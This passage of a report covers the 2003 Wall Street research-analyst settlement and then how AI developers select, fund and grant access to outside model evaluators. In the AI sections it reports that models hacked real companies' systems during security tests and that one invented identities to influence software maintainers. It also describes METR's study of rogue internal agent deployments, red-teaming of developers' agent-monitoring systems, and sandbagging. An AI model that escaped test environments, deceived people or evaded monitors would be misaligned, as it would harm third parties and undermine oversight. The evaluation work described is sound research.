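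The payment terms also affected the banks' incentives. Lehman's judgment fixed its research payment at $25 million over five years, with no obligation to pay more. If the Consultant spent less, the SEC's terms split the remainder equally between NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, so Lehman could not save money by getting the Consultant to buy less research. Lehman also set aside $1.25 million for the Consultant's own fees and costs. It would get back whatever was left of that money, which gave it a small incentive to keep those fees and costs low, but the regulators' power to approve the fee limited its ability to do so.

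#### Choosing the research firms

The research firms could not do any investment banking or be significant direct competitors of the bank in brokerage. The Consultant had to weigh any other conflicts of interest, the accuracy of a firm's past work, its staff, reputation and price, and how useful its research was to the bank's customers, including whether they read it. The Consultant also had to consider whether to get more than one outside opinion on some companies, such as those the bank had underwritten.

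Another criterion was whether a firm had a "client base and revenue stream broad enough to ensure its independence" from the bank. Citigroup's $75 million over five years came to $15 million a year, or $5 million for each of three firms if they shared it equally. A small research firm could easily depend on a contract of that size and so have a reason to avoid annoying Citigroup. Although the Consultant awarded the contract, the bank could still complain to the Consultant and might be a customer after the five years. A firm with many other subscribers could afford to lose the business. One of Merrill Lynch's choices was Morningstar, a large and well-known research company, according to WatersTechnology's *Banks Choose Independent Providers*.

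The Consultant had to use judgement in applying this criterion, since Addendum A sets no maximum share of a firm's income that could come from one bank. The criterion also depends on there being other customers. That was a reasonable assumption in 2003, when investors and fund managers were already paying for independent research and a Consultant could look for firms with plenty of such customers.

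The conflict of interest in Part III was also milder than the Monitor's, because the outside firms rated the companies the bank covered rather than the bank itself. An unfavourable opinion might embarrass the bank's analyst or irritate a client, but a bad finding from the Monitor was a finding against the bank. Yet the settlement banned significant past ties for the Consultant and not for the Monitor, and it had regulators approve the Consultant's fee directly. The length of the job may explain this, since the Consultant would spend the bank's money for five years while the Monitor carried out a single review.

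Part III was temporary from the start. Parts I and II had no fixed end, but new SEC or industry rules could replace them. The parties expected that after five years the SEC would agree to change or drop any rule that had not yet been replaced, unless it thought this would be against the public interest. A court would also have to approve. The SEC did not consent to ending the remaining rules until December 2025, again subject to court approval.

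## What the settlement changed, and why regulators ended it

Analysts became much less generous with their ratings after 2002, but the settlement was only one of several possible causes. Share prices had been falling for two years, which was likely to make analysts more pessimistic. NASD and the New York Stock Exchange had also introduced closely matching rules on research, NASD Rule 2711 and NYSE Rule 472, which applied to brokers generally, not only the banks that settled. *Securities Research* (2012), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, gives the sequence of events.

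| Date | Change | Who had to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2002 | Rules 2711 and 472: no pay for specific banking deals, no bankers supervising analysts, disclosure of conflicts | Brokers generally |
| February 2003 | Analysts must certify that reports give their own views | Analysts of shares and of bonds |
| July 2003 | Both rules amended: no analysts in pitches, no retaliation for unfavourable research | Brokers generally |
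| October 2003 | Court approves the judgments containing Addendum A | Ten banks, and two more from 2004 |
| April 2005 | Both rules amended: no analysts on roadshows | Brokers generally |

Any comparison of ratings before and after 2003 measures the combined effect of these rules and the falling market. Researchers can remove most of the market's effect by comparing analysts who rated the same shares at the same time. They also have to compare banks that settled with banks that did not, to separate the settlement's effect from that of the industry-wide rules.

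### Fewer buys, more sells

Brad Barber and three co-authors studied 438,000 recommendations that 463 banks and brokers made on more than 12,000 companies between January 1996 and June 2003. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004) summarises the results. When ratings were most lopsided, 74 percent were buys and 2 percent were sells. By the end of June 2003, the figures were 42 and 17 percent.

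Ratings changed fastest in the second half of 2002, when Rule 2711 began to require every research report to show the percentages of the firm's ratings that were buys, holds and sells. In those six months buys fell from 60 to 45 percent and sells rose from 5 to 14 percent, accounting for nearly half of the total fall in buys and more than half of the total rise in sells. Reuven Lehavy, a co-author, credited both the new rule and the weak economy. Fear may also have contributed, since the Merrill case had become public only that spring.

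Addendum A cannot have caused any of this, because the sample ends four months before Judge Pauley approved it. According to GAO, the banks that later settled cut their buy ratings more sharply than other firms after Rule 2711 was introduced, but they were also the banks under investigation.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) extended the comparison past the settlement, using ratings from November 2000 to August 2002 and from September 2002 to December 2004. Analysts whose firm had recently underwritten a company's shares ("affiliated" analysts) were more likely than others to rate it a buy in the earlier period, but not in the later one. Even then, they were still reluctant to issue negative ratings. An earlier version of the study, by Wang, Kadan and colleagues, found that unaffiliated analysts were also reluctant to be negative about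 companies that had recently sold shares, possibly because some hoped to win the company's next deal.

Ratings also became less informative overall, which usually means that share prices moved less when the ratings came out. Kadan and colleagues found that buy ratings became rarer and more informative, while holds and sells became more common and less informative. This is plausible because when only 2 percent of ratings were sells, a sell was alarming, and many investors probably read a hold as a polite sell. Many brokers switched from a five-step to a three-step rating scale in these years, so some of the shift may be relabelling.

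In a study included in GAO's review, Ran Barniv and colleagues used analysts' earnings forecasts from January 1993 to May 2005 to estimate what each share was worth, then checked whether the analysts recommended the shares priced below that estimate. Before late 2000, analysts tended to favor shares that looked expensive. This mismatch shrank after the SEC stopped companies from giving material news only to chosen analysts, and after the rules of 2002 and 2003, analysts tended to favor shares that looked cheap. Something other than their forecasts had evidently been driving the earlier ratings, although the researchers had to assume a valuation formula and the analysts may have used different ones.

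The evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. Of two studies of earnings forecasts that GAO reviewed, one found that analysts had overestimated earnings by less since the settlement, and the other found that investment banks' forecasts had become less accurate relative to everyone else's. Of three studies that measured how much investors could make from the recommendations, only one found an improvement. A money manager told GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better.

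### Banks that settled and banks that did not

*Independents' day?* (Clarke, Khorana and colleagues, 2011) compared analysts at firms with banking business with independent analysts, who had no banking conflict. The independents' firms did not manage a share offering or advise on a merger during the sample period, November 2000 to December 2007. Analysts at firms with banking business issued fewer "strong buy" ratings after the reforms than before, and fewer than the independents did. Both groups faced the same market, so market conditions alone are a poor explanation for the difference. But the firms with banking business were subject to Rule 2711 whether or not they had settled, so this comparison can't isolate the settlement's effect. An earlier version of the study, from 2006, found no effect on the relative bias of earnings forecasts, according to *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*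 (Hovakimian and Saenyasiri, 2010).

Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller came closest to isolating it, using data from 1998 to 2009. They began with the gap between each analyst's recommendation and the median recommendation on the same stock (Larocque 2017, *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*). If the median recommendation is hold and the analyst at the company's underwriter says buy, that analyst is one step above the median. If a falling market then leads every analyst to lower their recommendation by one step, the gap stays the same. They defined affiliation more broadly than most earlier studies, counting bond underwriting and merger advice as well as share offerings.

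Let *B* be the average gap for affiliated analysts minus the average gap for unaffiliated ones. In simplified form, the comparison is then

settlement's effect = (change in *B* at the 12 sanctioned banks) − (change in *B* at other banks)

The second term removes the effect of any rule that applied to everybody. *B* fell by as much as 81 percent at the sanctioned banks after the settlement, and had disappeared by the end of the period. It stayed strong at the other banks, where affiliated analysts still issued more positive ratings and fewer negative ones. Larocque concludes that the industry-wide rules were largely ineffective at large banks outside the settlement.

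This is the best evidence that the settlement worked, but regulators did not choose the twelve banks at random. They were among the biggest firms, had just been through a public investigation, and could expect to be the first suspects if the misconduct recurred. A bank with that history has reason to behave well whatever its court order contains. In the earlier formula for when shading is worthwhile, the settlement probably raised both *q*, the chance of exposure, and *L*, the loss if exposed. SEC staff also told GAO that some other brokers had voluntarily followed the settlement's terms, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

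The enforcement record fits Larocque's finding, although the numbers are small. In 2007 NASD and the exchange's regulatory arm merged into the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's main self-regulator. From 2005 to 2010, FINRA and its predecessors took ten actions under Rule 2711 over conflicts between research and banking. Five were against settlement banks, mostly over disclosure. Of the five against other firms, three were for letting bankers influence analysts' pay, which is much closer to the original offence.

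Examiners also checked the banks' compliance with the settlement 36 times in those years and found problems in eight cases. Most were trivial, such as a missing page reference. But one bank's firewall had failed for nearly nine months to block electronic messages between bankers and analysts.

### What happened to the independent research

The banks began offering outside research to customers around July 2004. BNY Jaywalk, one of the main suppliers, distributed many firms' research through a single platform and had won contracts at four of the ten banks when the first choices became known, according to WatersTechnology's *Independence Day*. A distributor presumably suited Consultants who needed opinions on hundreds of companies at once.

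Few customers seem to have wanted the independent research. Crossing Wall Street's *The $74 Million Research That No One Wants*, a November 2005 blog post, quotes a press account of the Consultants' first reports. The ten banks had spent nearly $74 million by the middle of 2005. Less than 1 percent of the hits on Lehman's website were for the research. Goldman Sachs had spent $8 million, and its three websites for the research drew 408 visitors in July 2004 and about 722 in their best month of 2005. Even if every month of the first year had matched that one, Goldman would have paid more than $900 per monthly visitor.

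Credit Suisse First Boston reported 110 retail users in a year, but it had few retail customers, and most of its 10,000 website hits came from its own brokers. Website traffic figures also exclude customers who saw the independent ratings on their account statements or heard about them from a broker. Merrill's Consultant thought customers were using the reports extensively, though she had received little feedback.

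Choosing the research was expensive. UBS paid its Consultant $1.6 million over two years, or about $800,000 a year, on top of the $5 million a year it owed for the research itself. That added roughly a sixth to the annual bill, though some of the Consultant's fee went to startup costs.

The research was also not very good. *Independent analyst research* (Buslepp, Casey and Huston, 2024) compared the reports that the settlement paid for with other reports by the same firms, which holds each firm's general ability constant. The settlement-funded reports were of lower quality, and they got worse in the later years, when the firms no longer expected the money to continue. The contracts may have required firms to cover companies they would not have chosen, which would explain some of the gap but not the decline.

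Independent analysts were not generally better informed than the banks' analysts either. In *Do independent research analysts issue more or less informative recommendation revisions?*, Casey (2013) found that share prices reacted less to independents' rating changes than to those of the banks' analysts. Portfolios that followed the banks' analysts also generally did better. After the settlement, the market's reaction to the banks' upgrades grew by 18.7 percent, so investors apparently trusted those analysts more.

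Part III of Addendum A removed the research firms' reason to flatter anyone, but gave them little reason to work hard. The intended readers paid nothing for the research and mostly didn't read it, the banks paid because they had to, and the contracts had an end date. A Consultant could drop a firm that did poor work, but that threat weakened as the final year approached. Any plan to pay AI evaluators out of a neutral fund would face the same problem.

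For most of the banks, the obligation ended in July 2009. Later motions to change the settlement did not cover Part III because it had already expired. IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014) reports that the independent research business grew over the decade. Research that companies commission and pay for themselves, the simplest form of issuer-pays, also grew.

### Toys "R" Us

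In 2014 FINRA fined ten banks because their analysts had helped them compete for a planned IPO of the retailer Toys "R" Us. *Developments in Banking Law* (2015), a legal review, lists Barclays, Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Deutsche Bank, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Needham. FINRA also found that six of the ten lacked adequate internal procedures to prevent such conduct. Seven of the ten had signed the settlement, so at least three of those six were settlement banks. Yet the Independent Monitors had concluded by early 2006 that all twelve settlement banks' policies were generally effective.

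The case shows that the ban on pitching could fail at many banks at once when a large fee was available, but not that the analysts' published ratings were biased. Ratings at the settlement banks may have stayed as unbiased as Larocque found them in 2009, even while analysts helped to win business in private. The breach still mattered because an analyst implicitly promises a good rating in a pitch.

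Both sides of the later argument have used the case. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, cited the behaviour of an analyst at a bank outside the settlement as a warning of what would happen without the settlement. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied that analysts at several settlement banks had done the same thing over the same offering, so the settlement had not prevented it. He added that FINRA had punished everyone under its own rules. Cook is right that the case does little to support Levitt's argument, but it is also weak evidence against the chaperone rules. The ban on pitching is not in GAO's list of the main settlement terms that survived a 2010 court order, so by 2014 the ban that the banks broke was probably only a FINRA rule.

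### How the court order came to an end

In 2009 the settlement banks asked the court to remove most of Part I of Addendum A and one disclosure requirement in Part II. They argued that they should follow the same rules as other firms. They would have liked to end the whole addendum, but the SEC wanted to keep some of it. On 15 March 2010 the court approved every change but one. The SEC had agreed to let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a chaperone, as long as the analysts said only what they might tell a customer. Judge Pauley refused because he thought this would undermine the separation between analysts and bankers.

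The rules that survived included the separate offices, the oversight committees, the chaperones for conversations about deals, and the bans on bankers' involvement in research budgets and individual coverage decisions.

Two years later GAO recommended that the SEC formally assess whether to turn these remaining terms into rules for all firms. SEC staff thought the terms could protect more investors if they applied to more firms. FINRA officials objected that some of the terms would be costly, especially for small firms that had not been accused of misconduct.

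FINRA's Rule 2241, which the SEC approved in 2015, resolved most of this in FINRA's favour. It replaced Rule 2711 and, by Cook's count, covers more than 250 firms besides the remaining settlement banks. Bankers may not supervise analysts, influence their pay or review draft research, and analysts may not solicit banking business. Firms must also find and manage other conflicts that could affect research, and they may not give reports to favoured customers first. The rule has no general requirement for chaperones. Instead, each firm must design barriers that are reasonable for its own business.

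The banks filed motions in June and December 2025 to end what was left of Addendum A, relying partly on Rule 2241. On 5 December the SEC consented and told the court that the change was in the public interest. Judge Jennifer Rochon granted the request in Merrill's case on 16 December, according to NYU Law's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2025), and Cook confirms that the court approved the modifications. The structural rules had lasted a little over 22 years.

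### The argument over ending it

The banks complained that the firewall blocked harmless contacts. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives some of their examples: a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in number of a public call, listen silently to an analyst's call with a company's management, or tell an analyst that a client wanted an introduction. It is hard to see how allowing these contacts would hurt anyone, but a bank could have asked the court to allow them individually, and these examples don't show that unchaperoned conversations about a deal are safe.

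In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda (2025) pointed out that the terms had come from a negotiated enforcement case, without the public comment that a normal rule goes through. He also argued that the settlement had helped reduce the amount of research on small and medium-sized companies.

This is plausible, since a rule that makes research less useful to bankers gives a bank less reason to fund it. But Addendum A still allowed banks to support research from the revenue of the whole firm, and Uyeda does not estimate how much coverage was lost because of it. Cook attributes the decline to several factors, and Uyeda himself mentions that European and British rules on selling research had made matters harder.

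Levitt made the critics' case in the *Wall Street Journal* on 21 December 2025, focusing on the loss of the chaperones. In 2003 he had told Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* that the settlement meant little without a complete separation of research and banking. A consumer group made a similar point to GAO, saying that as long as one firm does both, analysts know that a negative rating can hurt the firm's profits and therefore their own pay. This continuing conflict explains how Levitt could consider the settlement too weak and still object to losing it.

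The strength of the overlap argument depends on whether Rule 2241 works better than the rules it replaced. Much of what Cook lists in Rule 2241's favour, including the bans on pitching and on pay for banking work, was already in Rule 2711 by the end of 2003. Banks outside the settlement followed Rule 2711 for years, and Larocque found strong bias at those banks until at least 2009. Rule 2241 may do better, since it requires firms to look for conflicts and gives FINRA broader grounds to punish firms. But the studies that justify confidence in the settlement don't cover Rule 2241.

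Cook also notes that none of the SEC's and FINRA's later research cases were brought under the settlement, though GAO counted two earlier FINRA actions against banks that had failed to tell customers about the independent research the settlement required. The small number of cases is ambiguous, because it could mean that banks were complying.

### Separation, disclosure and purchased research as separate remedies

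The sanctioned banks got all three remedies at about the same time, along with large fines, so Larocque's 81 percent reflects their combined effect. Soon after the settlement, the remaining bias at those banks came from analysts who had worked there before it, while newly hired analysts showed none. The same firewall and pay rules applied to both groups, so if those rules had been enough on their own, the existing analysts should have shown no bias either. Larocque suggests a change in culture, hiring or training. The firewall may have contributed to that change. Two of the Independent Monitors thought that physically separating the departments reinforced the message that bankers and analysts were not supposed to talk, even though they could easily meet outside the office.

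Disclosure can help investors when it gives them numbers they can compare. Barber and his co-authors found that buy ratings from the brokers who issued the fewest buys outperformed those from the brokers who issued the most by about half a percentage point a month. So the rating percentages that Rule 2711 required in every report helped investors judge how seriously to take a "buy". Written warnings were less useful. Brokers told GAO that the disclosures had become too long and complicated to be useful, and investors' associations said they did not reveal how serious a conflict was.

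Firms can also express enthusiasm through a label that the required figures don't capture. After the settlement, analysts often used a "top pick" label for their favourite stocks. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* finds that these were more likely than ordinary buys to be shares in banking clients, although they were also better investments on average. Unlike retail investors, institutions could tell the good top picks from the bad ones.

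The independent research is the hardest of the three to judge, because it could have helped without being widely read. From 2004 to 2009 each bank knew that its customers would see outside ratings printed next to its own, which might have discouraged it from issuing a "buy" it could not defend. The last of the bias at the sanctioned banks disappeared during those same years. The low readership makes this explanation less likely, but a proper test would require tracking the banks' ratings after July 2009, when the outside opinions stopped. Larocque's data end that year.

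## How AI developers choose, pay and give access to outside evaluators

The 2003 settlement set out in a court order how a bank could choose, pay and dismiss the people who checked its work. AI developers and evaluators have mostly used private contracts instead, negotiating each one separately. Brundage and colleagues report that regulators and the public rarely see the terms.

By one estimate, the specialised nonprofits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff between them in January 2026. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research mainly tests models for deception, SecureBio for dangerous knowledge of biology, and Irregular, a security company, for hacking ability. Transluce, another nonprofit, specialises in examining models' internal workings.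 Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release.

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. It traced every evaluation in them to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal, leaving about 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per system card. Different developers often used the same outside evaluators, some of which had funding from developers they were helping to evaluate. The money came from a small group of philanthropies, companies and governments, and it was more concentrated than chance would explain.

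These figures depend on what developers disclose in their system cards. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, which makes their funders hard to trace. The 68 percent figure is too high if developers leave out some outside tests, and too low if they leave out some of their own. The count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month-long investigation.

### One engagement from start to finish

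An outside evaluation usually starts when a developer decides it wants one. OpenAI's safety framework provides for outside testing "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes these terms, gave OpenAI 25 percent for its commitment to having third parties replicate its evaluations. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that the Forum's members also choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what they expect to be most informative.

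Evaluators can turn work down, and because they cannot test everything, they favour riskier models and engagements they can learn from. But they cannot examine an unreleased model without the developer's invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, and METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three were about models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

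#### The contract

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) is unusual because it includes excerpts from real contracts. Every outside evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. In the excerpts, OpenAI's confidential information includes whatever OpenAI shares, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. The evaluator may publish its work only if the use is noncommercial, the publication reveals nothing confidential without OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI has approved it in writing.

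The rules for unreleased models are stricter. Their outputs are confidential, and so is anything the evaluator learns by using them. This restriction mostly ends at launch, because it applies only if the model is still not public on the date the evaluator wants to publish. But the definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots", and OpenAI may never release an early version or one without safeguards. Read literally, the clause keeps findings from such a version confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is less strict. It ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts noncommercial research on models that are already public.

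OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the contract excerpts do not limit it to those two grounds, so if OpenAI rejected a draft for another reason, the evaluator would have little basis in the contract for objecting.

For other developers, most of the public detail comes from the evaluators. Anthropic gave METR internal material, including an unredacted version of its report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, so METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) could discuss what Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. An appendix describes the review process, and METR (2026) promised to update the review if changes to the public version affected its opinions. Google DeepMind has also used outside evaluators but has disclosed less about the arrangements.

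Evaluators also withhold some information from their own staff. The confidentiality rules described in METR (2026) assign information to six levels of secrecy. Under these rules, only the METR researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's plans, but colleagues who might object to a lenient report may not know that anyone is writing it.

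#### Access and time

The developer then decides what the evaluator can use. Brundage and colleagues sort access into four kinds.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to whatever the evaluator types in |
| Gray-box | The same, plus part of the model's workings, such as its reasoning traces |
| White-box | All of the above, plus the model's full internal activity, its design and its weights (the numbers that training produces) |
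| Outside-the-box | Material around the model, such as training data, source code, internal documents and versions without safeguards |

Most evaluators get black-box access, often the same as any paying customer's. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave its outside testers early versions of the model and some internal results. Those testing for biological and hacking risks could use the model with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read its reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. These traces may be the only evidence that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

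According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data, model internals or even basic documents about training. Some developers also capped the number of questions so tightly that testing became very slow, and others changed the model during the test without saying so. Some bugs appeared only after hours of running a benchmark, when it was expensive to start again.

As of September 2026, most outside evaluations still did not include developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). There were a few exceptions. METR's *Updates* describe an exercise, published in March 2026, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring the AI agents that work inside the company. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with an employee of Redwood Research.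 Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities, which suggests that this kind of access is worth having.

Evaluators with early access rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch, and some had only days. Certifying an aircraft, by comparison, takes months. The developer decides how long the test can last, because it chooses both the launch date and the day it hands over the model.

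#### The draft and the published report

Developers' rights over an evaluator's draft vary by engagement. In August 2025, METR opened its report on GPT-5 with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website. The communications team's involvement suggests that the review may have covered more than secrecy and accuracy. The note was still valuable, because without it readers would have assumed that the report was METR's alone.

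SecureBio sends developers its reports in advance so they can point out confidential business information. It does not let them remove results for being unfavourable, and if it leaves something out, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

The developer writes the system card, so it decides how to summarise the outside tests. Some cards leave out the methods or even the evaluator's name. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to keep its findings from being taken out of context. Whether an evaluator can do this depends on its contract.

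In a methodology review, outside evaluators examine the developer's own tests instead of running new ones. OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model it planned to let anyone download and modify. The reviewers recommended changes to experiments that measured how dangerous a modified version could become. OpenAI adopted some of the changes, published a list of them and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. It was not obliged to do any of this, but the published reasons let readers judge whether the rejections were sensible.

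#### The next engagement

After publication, the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel unspoken pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models.

An evaluator's access can lapse. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a blog post from May 2024, found no sign that METR had received special access since then. Nothing suggests that this was a punishment, but METR had no right to be asked again.

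Public criticism does not always end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. Anthropic still had METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. But METR is probably the best-known evaluator in the field, and Anthropic would have attracted attention by dropping it. A less prominent organisation could lose its access without anyone outside noticing.

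### METR's 2026 pilot

In early 2026 METR tried out better terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, with raw reasoning traces, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

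According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor changes in response. These terms were an improvement on earlier contracts.

Any company could also withdraw without METR announcing it, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The power to withdraw is more worrying. If a company could leave quietly after seeing a bad private assessment, the public report would cover only the companies content to stay, and readers could not tell whether any had left.

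METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. By its own account, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to removals, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping weak, marginal claims is good practice. But it is unclear whether METR would have dropped equally weak claims that favored the companies. METR takes no money from developers, so its admission is good evidence that access alone can influence an evaluator. It ran a second exercise from August to October 2026.

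### Hacking incidents and tighter access

In the summer of 2026 developers gained a strong reason to be more careful about access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached the internet during security tests at Irregular and broken into other organisations' systems. The developers blamed a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. Irregular said the models had not made a sophisticated escape from the test environment. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in another Irregular test in May, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In each case Gemini stopped after identifying the company as real.

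Four leading developers had therefore relied on the same outside company for a dangerous kind of test. UK AISI also had trouble in its own tests. In the most serious episode, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real people who maintain free software. According to ComplexDiscovery, the institute said the attempts failed and no model had escaped its test environment.

In August OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies high-risk tests, agrees on their scope, and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover OpenAI's expectations for isolating and monitoring the model, stopping a test, and reporting incidents. The announcement did not change any terms. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve the value of rigorous independent evaluation.

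Evaluators of dangerous abilities need to test models with fewer safeguards and with network access, because otherwise they can't see everything an attacker could do. Any new conditions will probably restrict this access most. The developers' security concern is legitimate. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes that the attackers got no sensitive information. But the company that decides which security conditions are necessary also has an interest in the test results, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a restriction is needed for security or just suits the company.

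### How the evaluators support themselves

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation in money, free use of its models, or both. It says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the offer, and evaluators disagree about whether they should take developers' money.

METR does not accept payment from AI developers. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to refuse developers' money. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier AI company.

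METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", the small units of text by which developers charge for their models. It uses them for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they subsidise the whole organisation. If developers withdrew them, METR would lose this subsidy as well as access.

AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for its 2026 audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

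Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay, as their counterparts in established industries do. Apollo generally asks its clients for a market rate. To limit conflicts of interest, it refuses pay that depends on the outcome and accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer may not work on that developer's evaluation. The rule on grants and investments is sensible because it stops a developer from rewarding a favourable report with money outside the contract, but the developer could still reward the report by hiring Apollo again.

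SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and charges others nothing. It discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied.

Irregular, a commercial company, raised $80 million in September 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, at a reported valuation of $450 million. Its investors will expect it to grow, and its best-known work is for the developers whose models it tests. According to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular scores a model's hacking ability and then recommends safeguards. The recommendations may simply be part of a useful report, but if Irregular later tested safeguards it had recommended, it would be judging its own advice, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

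The government institutes don't need developers' fees. UK AISI has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and CAISI has considerably less. Developers' cooperation with them is still voluntary. METR lists UK AISI among its supporters, so their views are not entirely independent of each other.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over undisclosed developer funding concerned a mathematics test. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of original, very hard problems. Epoch did not say then that OpenAI had paid for it, and acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2 percent.

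In January 2025 it came out that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check results independently.

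Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, but people who saw the o3 score in December had no way to know that they were relying on that promise. The funding and the access were separate problems. OpenAI could have paid for FrontierMath without seeing any of the answers, and readers would not have learned from a full disclosure of the payment that OpenAI had seen them.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It also says that it tries to charge its partners at least as much as industry consultants would, and that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. The stocks give Epoch a small financial interest in the industry it measures, but readers can take that interest into account because Epoch discloses it.

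Keeping some test questions private can also reveal whether a developer has broken a promise not to train on the others. SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely private and regularly compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. A model trained on the questions its developer could see should do suspiciously better on them. SecureBio also reports only overall scores, so that developers can't work out which questions to train on.

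### What evaluators are asked to disclose

Several groups have proposed rules for what an evaluation report should tell its readers. Evaluators have their own version, AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that members adopt voluntarily. Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio and three other organisations founded the forum in December 2025. The standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and sensitive information.

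SecureBio has explained how it applies each part. In its reports, it discloses who funded the assessment and any other relevant conflict of interest. It lists the model versions it tested and how long it had access to them, and says if that access was too limited for a sound judgement. It also describes the tests, tools and settings. Readers could use these details to tell whether a model passed a thorough test or a hurried one, which they couldn't learn from the score alone.

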